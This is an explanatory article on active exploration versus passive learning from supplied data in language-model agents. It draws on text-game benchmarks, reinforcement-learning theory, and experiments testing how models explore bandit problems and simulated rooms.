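# Active exploration and passive reception in language-model agents that learn from their own interactions

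## What an agent's experience is, and what makes it active or passive

In research on language-model agents, active exploration means choosing actions, tasks or goals for the information they are likely to yield. Passive reception means learning only from data that someone else collected, or from whatever turns up while the agent works on a task. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have worked on this distinction for decades, under names such as active learning and curiosity. It matters again now that language models run commands, browse websites and play text games, and can learn from the results.

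A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop, so that its text has effects and the effects come back to it as more text. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, define agents as systems that act, observe the results and use that feedback to adapt how they act. They divide a language-model agent into the model and the harness, the surrounding code that builds prompts, calls tools and tracks state.

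### The agent loop

In each round, the agent reads an observation, chooses an action and reads the result. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a game, a website or a code repository. An episode is one attempt, from a starting state until success, failure or a limit on the number of steps, and the trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each next action. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) writes it as π(a | c), where a is the next action and c is the context, meaning every observation and action so far. *ReAct* also lets the agent write "thoughts", which are reasoning that enters the context but doesn't change the environment.

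*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of text games in which an agent carries out six types of household chore, such as cleaning, heating or cooling an object and then putting it somewhere. The opening text lists the furniture and appliances but not their contents, and a failed action returns only the words "Nothing happens".

In one of these games, the agent must put a clean knife on a countertop in a kitchen. The opening text names 25 places, including six cabinets, three drawers, three countertops and a sink, and the agent doesn't know which of them holds a knife. Yao and colleagues show a prompted model solving this game in 16 actions. The agent went to all six cabinets, all three drawers and countertop 1, found a knife on countertop 2, cleaned it at the sink and put it on countertop 1.

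The task reward is the score for completing the assigned task. In the knife game it is 1 for success and 0 for anything else, but other environments give partial credit. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) simulates ten connected locations in text, with up to 200 types of object, where an agent carries out 30 tasks from elementary-school science, such as testing whether a fork conducts electricity. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the agent meets sub-goals. In the paper's experiments, an episode lasted at most 100 steps. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions, where an agent searches, clicks through pages and buys an item. The agent receives a reward, also between 0 and 1, only when it makes the purchase, and the amount depends on how well the item matches the requested type,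 attributes, options and price.

Any agent in such a setting must choose between exploration, acting to learn more, and exploitation, acting on what it already believes to work. Lopes and Montesano (2014) describe the standard formal version, the multi-armed bandit, in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, a survey from before the era of language models. A player picks one of several arms in each round and receives a reward. The player's loss, called regret, is the difference between the reward collected and the reward that someone who knew the best arm from the start would have collected. Trying an unfamiliar arm may reduce reward now but also reduce regret later. In the knife game, looking uses up steps, and Shridhar and colleagues cut an episode off after 50. An agent can also explore too little, committing to a plan from prior knowledge before it has learned how this particular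 environment works. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this premature exploitation in *Look Before You Leap*.

### One kitchen, three kinds of experience

Suppose first that the agent learns about the knife game from supplied data, which is experience that someone or something else collected. Yao and colleagues gave their model such data in the prompt, as trajectories of similar chores written out by people. In one, the player looks for a lettuce in the fridge, finds it on the dining table, walks to the sink, cleans the lettuce there and puts it back on the table. Because the player makes no mistakes, such as trying to clean the lettuce from across the room, the example doesn't show that walking to the sink is necessary.

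The same model, prompted with examples of this kind but without the thoughts, failed the knife game on this point. It found the knife at its second stop, carried it to another countertop and issued the command to clean it with the sink from there. It then tried to pick up a second knife while still holding the first. Neither command had any effect, and the model repeated the same cycle of commands until the transcript ended. This is incidental experience, which is what an agent happens to observe through its own actions while it pursues a task. The failures fit two rules of the game (you must stand at the sink to clean, and you can hold only one object), but the agent was not trying to establish any rule, and it never ran the simple test of going to the sink.

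Incidental experience covers little of the environment even when the agent succeeds. In the 16-action run, the agent visited six closed cabinets and drawers and opened none of them. By the end it had seen the contents of six of the 25 places. It never went to countertop 3, which held a second knife, as the failed run shows. None of this mattered for the task, but it might matter for the next task in the same kitchen, such as one that needs a cup or a credit card.

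Active exploration of this kitchen would mean opening the closed cabinets and drawers, visiting countertop 3, and trying the cleaning command both away from the sink and beside it, in order to learn what happens. Ye and colleagues give an example from an ALFWorld bedroom, where an agent they had trained to explore was given no task. The agent tried to examine a book on the bed and got "Nothing happens". It picked the book up, checked what it was carrying and examined the book again, which worked. It tried to take a laptop while still holding the book, and failed. After 49 steps it stopped and wrote a summary, which included the rules that the agent can examine only an object it is holding and can hold only one object at a time.

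So experience can be passive in two senses, either because someone else chose the actions, as with the lettuce, or because the agent chose them only for the task, as in both runs with the knife. A learner can be active in one sense and passive in the other. Shridhar and colleagues trained the same network in two ways on ALFWorld's text games. One version learned from recorded demonstrations by a rule-based expert. The other acted in the games itself, increasingly without the expert's help, while the expert supplied the correct action for each situation it got into. On the full mix of tasks, the first version succeeded in 10% of games in familiar rooms and 9% in unfamiliar ones, and the second in 19% and 22%. By acting, the second version met the situations its own mistakes led to, which are rare in a competent expert's recordings. Neither version looked for anything beyond what its task required,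 so the comparison isolates only the effect of who chose the actions.

Lopes and Montesano count learning as active only when the agent itself decides which information would best serve its learning. They exclude data from people or other agents, from fixed paths, and from random movement. An agent that moves randomly around the kitchen is therefore not exploring actively, even though it chooses its own actions. The search for the knife is harder to classify. The agent went from cabinet to cabinet to gather information, but it was looking only for the knife's location, which the task required, and it stopped once it knew. It seems best to treat this as a matter of degree. The search was a narrow piece of exploration inside an assigned task, and whatever else the agent saw in the cabinets was incidental.

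The agent's goal also matters. "Put a clean knife on a countertop" is a task, and the agent succeeds when the kitchen is in a certain state. "Find out whether cleaning works away from the sink" is a goal of learning something, and the agent succeeds when it has the answer, even if the answer is no. Either kind of goal could come from a person or from the agent. Ye's bedroom explorer had no chore, but it was prompted to understand the environment through systematic exploration, so a person had assigned it a goal of learning. An agent left alone in the kitchen would be setting its own goal if it decided to see what the drawers hold or to practise chilling a tomato. Lopes and Montesano treat the ability to set one's own goals separately and call it curiosity.

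### Where the learning stays

An agent must keep what it finds out somewhere to make use of it, and there are three places to keep it. The first is the context, the text in front of the model when it chooses its next action. Adapting to information in the context while the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed is called in-context learning. It takes effect immediately but doesn't last, because the next episode starts from a fresh prompt. Even within an episode, the harness may drop older material. For example, a ScienceWorld prompt printed in *State2State* (2026) gives the model the task, the current observation and only the most recent earlier observations and actions. An agent may also fail to use information that is in its context. The agent that could not clean its knife had several identical failures in its record and kept repeating them.

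An external memory is a store outside the model, from which the harness copies material into later prompts. It might hold a note such as "go to the sink before cleaning". The harness can fill this store with whatever happened, or the agent can go out and gather material for it. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these as passive recorders and goal-driven collectors. The bedroom explorer's summary works as a small external memory, because Ye and colleagues put such summaries into the prompt when the agent later gets a task.

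The third place to store a lesson is the model's weights. A lesson in the weights takes no room in the prompt and carries over to every later episode, but putting it there requires a training run, and nobody can read or correct it as they could a note. The rule about the sink is worth training in because it holds in every kitchen. The fact that a knife is on countertop 2 is not, because ALFWorld puts objects in different places in different games, and a model with that fact in its weights would mostly be wrong. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that work on language models long focused on learning during training and now gives a growing role to learning during use.

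### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train an agent's weights on its own experience. The model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training changes the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. This works for text because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and therefore to every action it could write.

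A score of 0.6 might be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one, so the training algorithm needs a baseline to judge an attempt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, instead compares attempts at the same problem with one another, so it doesn't need a second network.

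For an agent, one step of GRPO goes as follows. The current model plays the same game several times; Ye and colleagues use groups of eight. Because the model samples its actions according to their probabilities, the trajectories differ. Each trajectory gets its reward. The algorithm then computes each trajectory's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

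The algorithm raises the probability of actions in trajectories with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Two mechanisms keep the change small. A clipping rule in the original version limits how much one update can gain by shifting any token's probability, and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

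Suppose two of eight attempts at the knife game succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage in GRPO depends only on how an attempt compares with others from the same prompt, which is why people usually run GRPO with many samples per prompt.

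The method can therefore only strengthen what the model already does some of the time. Shridhar and colleagues met an extreme case of this limit when they tried reinforcement learning on ALFWorld with a network that had to compose its commands token by token. They put the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-token command at about 7 in 10⁴⁴, and the agent made no meaningful progress. A large pretrained model starts far better off, because sensible commands are already likely. But the variety in its attempts still comes from random sampling, and in much of the literature on training, "exploration" means only this. *DeepSeekMath*, for instance, describes the answers sampled from the model during training as its exploration results. It reports that these fresh answers made better training material than answers sampled once from the starting model, with a gap that opened late in training,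 when the model had drifted from its starting point. The model gains this advantage by learning from its own current behaviour, without looking for anything.

The reward in this scheme also applies to the attempt as a whole, and in the basic version every token of a trajectory receives the same advantage, regardless of what it contributed. Suppose one of the six failed attempts at the knife game opened every drawer, found both knives, worked out that cleaning requires the sink, and then ran out of steps. It receives a reward of 0, the same as an attempt that issued one useless command 50 times, and the update makes all of its actions less likely, including the informative ones.

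## Why agents should seek experience, and when received experience is enough

An agent that could keep the findings of such a failed attempt would be better prepared for the next chore in that kitchen than one that had succeeded quickly. The argument for seeking such findings on purpose has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent can learn only from what it has observed, through its own actions or in supplied data.
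2. An agent that only pursues its task observes a narrow part of the environment.
3. Later tasks depend on facts outside that part.
4. So the agent should choose some of its actions for the information they will yield.

The conclusion follows only if nobody can supply the missing facts with less effort, and if the facts are worth the steps and risk it takes to find them. Most objections to active exploration dispute one of these two assumptions, and they hold in some environments but not in others. The conclusion is only that agents should take some exploratory actions, so a single case in which supplied data is enough doesn't refute it.

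### Where the argument comes from

The best-known version of the argument for seeking experience is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton. In mathematics, coding and science, they argue, AI developers have already used most of the human data that could still improve a strong agent, or soon will, and no human data contains theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. They also imagine agents trained on the thought of earlier periods. An agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way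 of thinking by testing it against the world, and an agent would have to do the same.

This is a strong case for learning from one's own experience but a weaker one for active exploration, because a system can produce 100 million proofs just by attempting the problems it is given. Silver and Sutton call for new exploration methods that find behaviour very different from human habits, but only as one item in a list of older ideas worth reviving.

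Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, concentrate on the premise that task work is narrow. Their example is an assistant that shops online. It finds good deals on Amazon, so it visits Amazon more often, and the data it collects consists more and more of Amazon's pages. Training on that data makes it better at Amazon, which earns it more reward there, until it never visits any other shop, even one with better prices. They call this the bootstrap problem, and they write the point at which the assistant gets stuck as

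θ* = argmin over θ of E[L(Z, θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, D(θ*) for the data that a model with weights θ* generates, Z for one piece of that data, and L for the training error. The equation describes a model that already fits its own data as well as it can. More training of the same kind does not change the model, and the data contain no evidence that other shops exist.

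Their remedy is to look for the data that would teach the model most, rather than just save whatever its use produces. A developer can do this too, for example by noticing that the assistant fails on certain websites and collecting demonstrations there. Because of the bootstrap problem, someone must look beyond the agent's habits, but whether that should be the agent depends on cost.

Luo and colleagues point out that knowledge goes out of date, which is a reason to expect that later tasks will need new facts. A strategy that once worked can fail as the environment changes, and the agent may get no warning because the old note in its memory still looks relevant. They describe active exploration as a loop in which past experience directs exploration and the results go back into memory. They identify three things that can drive the loop: reward signals that steer the agent towards more valuable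 states, curricula that set increasingly difficult tasks, and the reuse of past trajectories to make new exploration more efficient. They sort the aims of exploration into breadth (getting to know unfamiliar environments), depth (building advanced skills in one kind of task) and strategy (making better decisions over long plans). Their survey is qualitative and compares no results across methods, so it shows what researchers are trying but doesn't provide evidence that exploration is worthwhile.

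*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) provides some evidence of that kind by testing the premises about narrow experience and later tasks on a grid of 5 by 5 squares. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and must reach another corner on the same edge, so the best route covers 5 of the 25 squares. In the test, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal.

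The researchers compared two learners. Both keep a table of estimated future reward, Q(s, a), for each action a in each square s. One learner takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. The other takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a))

where N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried that action in that square, t is the total number of steps so far and c is a constant. The added term is large for actions that the agent has rarely tried, so the agent goes and tries them. Both learners soon found the best route from the training corner. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, only the second reliably found the best route from the new corner as well. The researchers had tuned each learner for its best test result, so poor settings don't explain the difference. Still, the test suits exploration unusually well. The goal stayed in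 the same place, the whole world contained about 100 combinations of square and action, and the facts that the first learner had skipped were exactly the ones that the test required.

### A lock with a million combinations

A combination lock shows how much the two ways of learning can differ. The lock has ten positions in a row, and at each one the agent picks one of four options. A wrong pick visibly resets the lock and ends the episode. Ten right picks open it, and the combination never changes.

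Suppose the learner receives logs of someone picking at random. Each episode succeeds with probability (1/4)¹⁰, so on average the logs contain one success per 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 episodes. A log of that length has a 37% chance of containing no successes. The failures help only a little, because three quarters of episodes end at the first position and only one in 4⁹ = 262,144 reaches the tenth.

Now suppose the learner picks for itself. In each episode it repeats the picks it knows are right, then tests one new option at the next position. There are 40 options to test (four at each of ten positions), so it needs at most 40 episodes. If it instead continues to the next position whenever a new option works, each failed episode eliminates one of the lock's 30 wrong options, so it opens the lock by the 31st episode.

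The random logs use up episodes on positions that a learner could work out in a few tries, while the active learner uses each episode to try something just beyond what it already knows. Reinforcement learning on task reward alone would not help a model that picks at random. With groups of eight attempts, as in the GRPO example, the model would need 131,072 groups on average to get one containing a success, and all advantages in the earlier groups would be zero.

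The example favours exploration in two ways. First, the reset is visible, so every failure shows which pick was wrong. If the lock gave no sign until the tenth pick, even the best learner would have to try the combinations one by one, taking about 524,000 episodes on average, half as many as random picking. Second, the combination stays the same. If it changed after each episode, nothing the agent found would be useful later. So active exploration is worthwhile when the environment gives informative responses along the way and what the agent learns stays true. ALFWorld's "Nothing happens" is a response of this kind, but a poor one, because it doesn't reveal why the command failed.

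### What passive data costs in theory

The lock is an extreme case, but it also underlies a general result. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, considered environments with S states, A actions in each state and episodes of H steps. Someone fixes a policy for collecting data in advance, a learner receives the logs, and the learner must produce a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible, with a chance of failure no greater than δ. They proved that in the worst environment this takes a number of episodes of at least the order of

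A^min(S−1, H) · ln(1/δ) / ε²

For the lock, A is 4 and H is 10, and there are more than ten states, so the first factor is 4¹⁰ again. The division by ε² accounts for random variation in the rewards, which the lock doesn't have. The hard environment in the proof is itself a combination lock.

The exponent is the smaller of two quantities, so passive learning needs an impractical amount of data only when episodes are long and there are many states. When each episode has a single step, the factor is just A, and according to the paper, passive and active collection are similarly effective in such bandit problems.

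Two further results rule out obvious ways around this limit. When the logs come from uniformly random actions, a learner cannot do much better by analysing them more cleverly, because the simplest method, which counts how often each action led to each state and then plans with those frequencies, already comes close to the lower bound. Collecting the data with a policy that is already good does not help in the worst case either. If a policy is within 2ε of the best, getting to within ε can still take exponentially many episodes, because the missing reward may lie in states that the policy almost never reaches.

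The bound makes the strong assumptions that whoever fixes the data-collecting policy knows nothing about the environment, and that the policy chooses each action from the current state alone, without adjusting to earlier results. But a person who records demonstrations usually knows the environment well. Xiao and colleagues observe that most promising results on learning from logs also use data from a slightly noisy copy of a near-perfect policy, which they consider unrealistic. The theorem therefore applies best to a new environment that nobody has learned to handle, which is also where the argument for exploration is strongest.

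### Two learners and one stream of data

The theorem concerns the amount of data. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) instead gave two learners identical data, with the only difference being that one of them chose the actions. The design was inspired by a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled pairs of kittens so that both saw the same moving scene but only one controlled the movement. Only the kitten in control developed adequate vision.

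In the machine version, two neural networks of the same design start from different random weights and learn to play Atari video games. Each network estimates the future score for each available action. When a network plays, it takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves. Only the active network plays during training, and both networks train on the same batches of its experience in the same order.

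The experiment covered 57 games. The passive network generally failed to learn from data that was enough for the active network. After 100 million steps, the two networks rated different actions highest in more than 75% of the situations that came up, averaged over the games.

Their explanation starts with gaps in the data. The active network mostly takes the action it estimates to be best, so the recordings contain little about the others, and both networks must estimate the other actions' values by generalising from the recorded data. If the active network overestimates an action, it takes that action, gets a poor result and corrects the estimate. If the passive network overestimates a different action, that estimate isn't corrected, because the active network rarely takes that action.

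Several variations support this account. The passive network did relatively better when the active one made more random moves, which fill some of the gaps. Extra training on the same data made the passive network worse. When 10–20% of its training data came from its own play, the difference shrank substantially, and with half it disappeared. In the harshest variation, the researchers copied a trained network, froze the original and trained the copy on a stream of the original's play. The copy started out as good as the original but quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

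These results bear more on the value of acting for oneself than on the value of seeking information, because the active network explored only at random. The networks also learned from nothing but the games, by a method that depends on estimating the value of actions nobody took. A language model that copies demonstrations doesn't estimate such values. The difference between the networks shrank greatly, and in some games vanished, when the passive network learned to copy the active one's estimates directly, which gave it information about every action. So a passive learner can do well if its data covers the choices it will later face.

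### When supplied data is enough

The lock has only 40 position-option pairs, and a log that contains each pair once reveals the whole combination. Xiao and colleagues point out that the general problem also becomes manageable if a learner can sample any action in any state directly, as some simulators allow. The number of samples then grows in proportion to S and A and to a power of the episode length, with no exponential factor. An expert who knows the combination can supply it in one episode of ten picks, whereas an explorer needs up to 31 episodes.

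In such cases, the assumption that nobody can supply the facts with less effort is false. The three premises still hold, because somebody had to visit the states in the log and had to know, or guess, that they would matter. A recorded demonstration also doesn't help if the next lock has a different combination or the next kitchen has a different layout. Supplied data is enough when someone has already mastered the environment, the later tasks are predictable and the facts don't change.

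An agent learns only from what it has observed, but pretraining means that a language model has in effect observed an enormous amount before its first action. Silver and Sutton concede that the strong prior knowledge in human data reduced the reliance on exploration. In the lock example, if a model can correctly rule out two of the four options at every position, random picking needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 episodes on average instead of more than a million, and the learner that tests one new option per episode needs at most 20 instead of 40. The active learner's advantage falls from a factor of about 26,000 to about 50. But if the model wrongly rules out the right option at even one position, it will never open the lock, which is an extreme case of premature exploitation. Pretraining also cannot supply facts that exist only in the environment at hand, such as which drawer holds a credit card today.

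The harm from exploration may also outweigh its benefits. If each wrong pick set off an alarm, 30 errors could be far too many. Xiao and colleagues note that experimenting can be impractical or dangerous in healthcare, education and autonomous driving, where the best option may be to collect data with a fixed policy that the people concerned have approved beforehand. Their bound then measures what is lost through this caution. Developers can avoid the danger by letting the agent explore a simulator, but Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette warn that an agent can find in a simulator only what its designers put there.

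### Learning to explore from other people's experiments

Even if an agent must explore, it might passively learn how. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this with a system of five variables, A to E, whose hidden causal links changed in every episode. The agent could first set each variable once and watch what happened to the others. It then had to make a given variable as large as possible. The researchers wrote an expert program that experimented on all five variables, worked out the links and chose the best action, and trained the agent only to imitate recordings of this expert.

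D never influenced E in the recordings, but in the test the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent still earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's better than any of four simpler rules did, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The agent learned to experiment on only those five, including in combinations that had never occurred in training.

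Explanations helped in harder settings. In one, the agent saw coloured, textured shapes on a screen and had to experiment to find out whether colour, texture or shape determined the reward. Agents learned and generalised much better when they were also trained to predict sentences explaining the result of each experiment. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, was tested on a text version of the task. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever determined the reward. Chinchilla could handle episodes in which the third feature did, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

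This changes our understanding of where exploration comes from, but the argument's conclusion still holds. The agents learned to experiment from recordings, but they still had to run experiments in the test, where watching without intervening was not enough. The recordings were also unusually good, because they showed an expert experimenting competently, and their supply was unlimited for the simpler task. For the lock, the equivalent would be recordings of someone opening many locks by keeping the picks that work and testing the next option. A learner could copy that method and use it on a lock with an unknown combination. Lampinen and colleagues explicitly deny that passive learning is as good as active learning, and expect agents with some active training to develop more robust strategies.

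Their result matters for language models because these models learn from text full of experiments, such as scientific papers and accounts of debugging, often with explanations attached. A model may therefore know a good deal about how to explore before it has acted, but that does not mean it will explore without being asked.

### Between demonstrations and exploration

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined demonstrations with the agent's own actions and used no reward. At each state in an expert's trajectory, the agent proposes several actions that differ from the expert's, and the researchers carry them out and record the results. In ALFWorld, for example, the agent might try to clean a lettuce immediately instead of walking to the sink, and the environment would return "Nothing happens".

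The researchers used these records in two ways, called implicit world modelling and self-reflection. In implicit world modelling, the model first trains to predict the next state from the current state and the action, then trains on the expert's actions as usual. Curiosity methods use improvement in prediction to decide what to try, but here the predictions serve only as training material. In self-reflection, the model compares the outcome of its own action with the outcome of the expert's and explains in writing why the expert's was better. It then trains to produce that explanation followed by the expert's action.

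The experiments covered eight benchmarks and three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows success rates in percent for Llama 3.1 8B on five of the benchmarks. In TravelPlanner, the agent must plan itineraries that satisfy a list of constraints, and in WebArena-Lite, it must complete tasks on realistic websites.

| Benchmark | Prompt only | Imitating the expert | With outcome prediction | With self-reflection |
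|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| WebShop | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| TravelPlanner | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

On the first three benchmarks, imitation accounts for most of the improvement, which supports the objection that demonstrations are often the most efficient source of experience. The low scores for prompting alone show that general knowledge did not prepare this model for these environments, although larger models start out better prepared. Learning from the agent's own actions added another 2 to 15 points.

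The agent's own actions helped more in unfamiliar situations. On ALFWorld tasks that differed from the training set, the success rate of the imitating model fell from 80.5% to 63.3%, while that of the model trained on outcome prediction fell only from 85.9% to 78.1%. Learning from its own actions also meant the agent needed fewer expert demonstrations. An eighth of the demonstrations on WebShop, and half on ALFWorld, was enough to beat imitation of the full set. After further training with GRPO on three benchmarks, models that had learned from their own actions generally outperformed those that had only imitated.

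A control experiment shows that the outcomes mattered. Zhang and colleagues also had the model write reasons for the expert's actions without seeing what any alternative would have led to. Training on those reasons produced lower success rates than plain imitation, 25.0% versus 47.3% on WebShop and 74.2% versus 80.5% on ALFWorld. The researchers suspect that such reasons can contain invented facts.

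The method is not yet active exploration. The agent chooses alternative actions using its current policy, without estimating which would teach it most, so it never tries an action that the policy wouldn't produce. Each alternative is a single step from a state the expert visited, so the agent never sees what lies two steps off the expert's route. The harness must also be able to restore each of those states, which is easy in a text game but often impossible on a live website.

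## How language models explore when nothing in training rewards it

Language models have already learned a great deal about experiments from their training text, and developers can influence how a model explores without retraining it. They can use the prompt to ask the model to try things or to lay out the evidence for it, change how much of its own history the harness shows it, and adjust the temperature, a setting that makes its choices more or less random. Tests with bandit problems, simulated rooms and games without instructions show how much each of these factors can affect exploration.

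### Five buttons

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a multi-armed bandit with five buttons as its arms. One button gave a reward on 60% of presses and the other four on 40%, and the model wasn't told which button was better. Each press was a new request with the game's description and history in the prompt, so all learning happened in context.

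Finding the good button takes many presses. Even after 20 presses of each button, the difference between two buttons' averages has a standard deviation of about 0.15, nearly as large as the true difference of 0.2. A player who always presses the button with the best average so far often gets stuck on a worse one. If this player starts by pressing each button once, the good button gives no reward with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four gives a reward with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87, so both happen in about 35% of games. The good button's average is then 0, and the player never presses it again because the average of a button that has given a reward can never fall to 0.

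GPT-4 behaved much like this player when its prompt simply listed the past presses and asked for the next one. In more than 60% of its 500-press games, it reached a point after which it never pressed the best button again. The researchers call this a suffix failure. Other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way, by pressing all the buttons about equally often throughout the game.

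The researchers varied five features of the prompt, which gave 32 designs. The prompt could describe buttons or advertisements, include a hint about the need to balance exploring and exploiting, and ask for reasoning before the answer. It could ask for one button or for a probability for each, and it could replace the list of past presses with a summary of the number of presses and average payoff for each button. In the whole study, only GPT-4 with the hint, the summary and the reasoning explored well. Over 40 games of 200 presses, it earned about as much as Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that draws a plausible payoff rate for each button from the evidence so far and presses the button with the highest draw.

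GPT-4 failed when the same prompt contained the raw list of results instead of the summary. So it could explore, but only when software summarized the results for it. A summary helps less when there are many options or when payoffs depend on changing circumstances, because the model may try each case only once or twice, and a table of averages is then hardly shorter than the list.

### Random choices

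A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the temperature τ determines how the scores become probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens j. Suppose the model answers with a single token to choose one of five buttons, and one button scores 4 points more than each of the others. The model presses that button 93% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 65% of the time at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the share approaches 100%. A higher temperature spreads presses over the other buttons, but it doesn't favour the ones the model knows least about unless its scores already do.

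Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran their prompts at temperature 0, to isolate deliberate exploration, and at temperature 1, to see whether randomness would help. The one successful combination ran at temperature 0. They also tested a simple algorithm that presses a random button with a fixed probability and otherwise presses the button with the best average so far. Lowering that probability made it more likely to get stuck, while raising it made it keep pressing buttons that it should have ruled out.

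### Proposing options and reading the record

If GPT-4 needed a summary, part of its trouble may have been interpreting the record of its past choices and their results rather than deciding what to try. Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested these two skills separately, on models up to GPT-5.2, in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*

In a test of exploitation, the model was given a finished record of button presses and payoffs and asked which button to press next. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often failed to name the button with the highest average payoff, especially when the record was long or the top two averages were close. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. This removes one cause of the 2024 failures, but the test didn't measure whether GPT-5-mini would have collected a good record itself.

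Harder versions showed weaknesses in the newer models too. In a contextual bandit, the player sees some information before each choice, and the payoffs depend on it. Here the model saw numbers on a screen, and each button's average payoff was a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. With two numbers and two buttons, GPT-5 models generally did better than GPT-4 models of similar size. Results got worse as the researchers added numbers, buttons and rounds. With five numbers, five buttons and 1,000 rounds, GPT-4o picked the right button about 60% of the time with the best form of summary, compared with 20% for random guessing. Linear regression, a textbook statistical method that runs in a fraction of a second, did much better.

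The researchers then replaced the numbers with descriptions of things in a room, and the buttons with actions such as eating the food or leaving. Linear regression chose correctly only about 70% of the time because the payoffs no longer followed a weighted sum, but GPT-5.2 still did clearly worse. Changing the temperature made no significant difference in any of these experiments, which is unsurprising when the task is to read evidence correctly.

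A Python interpreter improved results on the small numerical problem, and GPT-4 with the interpreter outperformed GPT-5.2 without it. The interpreter also raised the cost of the experiment from a few dollars to about $70 and the running time from under five minutes to more than six hours. The researchers couldn't give the GPT-5 models an interpreter at the time, so the results are little evidence of how a current model with a code tool would perform.

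Models did better at suggesting what to try. Harris and Slivkins tested this on the task of finding a good title for the abstract of a scientific paper. There are far too many possible titles for a bandit algorithm to try each one, and no obvious way to group them, so they had the model propose a small set and left a standard bandit algorithm to choose among them by trial. They did the same with film recommendations, where they compared the model's proposals with a hand-made division by genre, and with answers to philosophical questions. The model's proposals were far better than the comparison methods. As with the combination lock, this approach relies on the model's prior knowledge and carries the same risk, because the algorithm can never find an option that the model left off the list.

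### Exploring rooms or reading a log

Unlike a bandit player, who can see all the options from the start, an agent in a building must also decide where to look. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses generated indoor layouts of several rooms, with objects at fixed positions and facing fixed directions. The agent starts at a random spot, knowing only the number of rooms and the names of the objects. It can walk to an object it sees, turn, or observe a 90-degree field of view. It receives each observation either as text, with a rough direction and distance for each object, or as a picture. Its only task is to build an accurate map in as few steps as possible, and it decides when to stop.

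The model then answers questions that require the map, such as the direction from one object to another, what the room looks like from a given object, or the coordinates of every object. In the passive version of the test, the model instead reads a log of a prepared exploration and answers the same questions.

To see how efficiently an agent learns, the researchers count how many positions each object could still occupy, given everything the agent has observed. With N objects, M possible positions for each at the start, and C(i) positions left for object i, the score is

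E = 1 − Σ log₂ C(i) / (N log₂ M)

Suppose there are two objects and 64 positions. If the agent's observations determine the first object's position exactly and leave eight possible positions for the second, the score is 1 − (0 + 3)/(2 × 6) = 0.75. An observation that only confirms what earlier ones implied does not raise the score. The researchers used this score for the text version. For the picture version, where each view shows an object's position unambiguously, they used coverage.

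With pictures, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% after reading the log and 46.0% after exploring for itself. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.5% after reading the log and 57.3% after exploring. Scripted explorers reached the target coverage in about 9 steps. The models took at least 14, revisited areas, and produced maps that were no more accurate.

Both models did better with supplied data because a script had gone round the rooms and chosen more efficient views than the models did. The same model answered the questions in both versions, so the gap measures how well the model explores compared with the script, and is not evidence against active exploration. The script was also written by people who knew that the world consisted of rooms on a grid, which an agent in a new place would not know.

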